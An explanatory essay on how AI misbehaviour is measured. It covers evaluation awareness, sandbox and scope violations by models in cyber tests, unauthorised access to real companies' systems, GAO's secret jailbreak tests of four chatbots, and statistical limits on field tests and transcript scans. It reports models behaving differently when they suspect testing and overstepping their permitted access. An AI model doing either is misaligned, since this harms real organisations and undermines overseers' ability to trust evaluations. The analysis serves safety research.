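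Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". According to Help Net Security's November 2026 article on the release of Mythos 5.2, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running a model), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

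The newer model's lower measured rate of misbehavior could reflect a real improvement, greater suspicion of being tested, or both. Suppose two models each misbehave in 25% of the runs in which they don't suspect a test, and never in the runs in which they do. If the older model is unsuspicious in 80% of runs and the newer one in 10%, their measured rates are 20% and 2.5%. The newer model looks eight times as safe, although both misbehave equally often when they don't suspect a test.

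In one of its own tests, AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the usual safeguards against hacking disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better in the same scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

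The best way to test whether suspicion affects the model's behaviour is to change only what the model is told. Comparing runs with and without suspicion would not settle the question, because whatever made the model suspicious may also have affected its behaviour in other ways. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so believing that the harm was real seems to have made little difference for that model and scenario. This result can't be assumed to hold for newer models that are more suspicious to begin with.

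Mistaken beliefs can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A model that attacks what it believes is a practice target might hold back if it knew the target was real. Recognising a test could therefore raise the measured rate of misbehaviour as well as lower it.

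### Tests on products that people already use

Tests of released products avoid some of these problems, because the tester uses the same service as everyone else. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public in November 2026, reports that two of the platforms produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for an attack on the electricity grid. Each took less than 12 hours.

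The platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the testers got past them with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible. This test is much stricter than scoring by an automated judge, and it largely rules out the useless answers that make many jailbreak studies overstate success. GAO also notes that the information wasn't new. The platforms combined it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months.

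Four successes in four attempts show that a determined tester could obtain a plan from each service within a day. This is a worst-case finding, which is narrower than a general success rate of 100%. The four results don't show how many messages or accounts this took, how many people with less experience would have failed, or how often anyone tries. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

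The test can't rank the companies either. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO chose the four most used platforms and assigned each at random to one of two scenarios. Because each platform faced only one scenario, nobody can separate the strength of its safeguards from the difficulty of its task. GAO also labels the platforms A to D in its results, so readers of its summary can't tell which product gave which answer. Even so, the outcome is a reason for caution when a weaker search finds no problem. For example, the random search behind FAR.AI's leaderboard found no universal jailbreak for the leading Claude and GPT models.

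If all four attempts had failed, they would have proved much less. If each attempt counts as one campaign, four failures give an upper bound of 53% on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed. To estimate a rate, GAO would need to send many independent testers to the same platform with the same task and time limit, and publish the failures as well as the successes. If 12 out of 20 succeeded, the upper bound on a similar tester's chance of success would be about 78%.

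A field test that uses a different attacker can produce different results for the same product. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in November and December 2025 through accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, eight of the ten would help plan violent attacks. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers.

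Yet Claude was one of the four platforms whose safeguards GAO bypassed a few months later. The two findings are compatible, since a product can refuse most people who ask for help with violence and still help someone who knows how to bypass its safeguards. The versions may also have differed. The campaign's test used 18 scenarios, and even a chatbot that refused in all of them could fail in up to 15% of similar ones. The "eight out of ten" figure counts products and doesn't measure how often each one helped.

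Records of past use can supply the larger numbers that field tests lack, but the estimated rate depends on which records are counted. Anthropic first found three of its four unauthorised-access incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000 transcripts. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents in total, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because it includes a huge number of transcripts in which an incident may have been impossible. An upper bound on what a model does when it has the opportunity should count only transcripts with that opportunity. AISI's 43 runs all had internet access, and the rate of unsanctioned actions was 21%, with an upper bound of about 34%, although AISI used a different test and counted a broader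 kind of misconduct.

A scan can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. In the larger search, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. The known incidents served as positive controls, but finding four out of four is compatible with a search that finds only 47% of such cases. They were also an easy test, because all four came from evaluations built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search.
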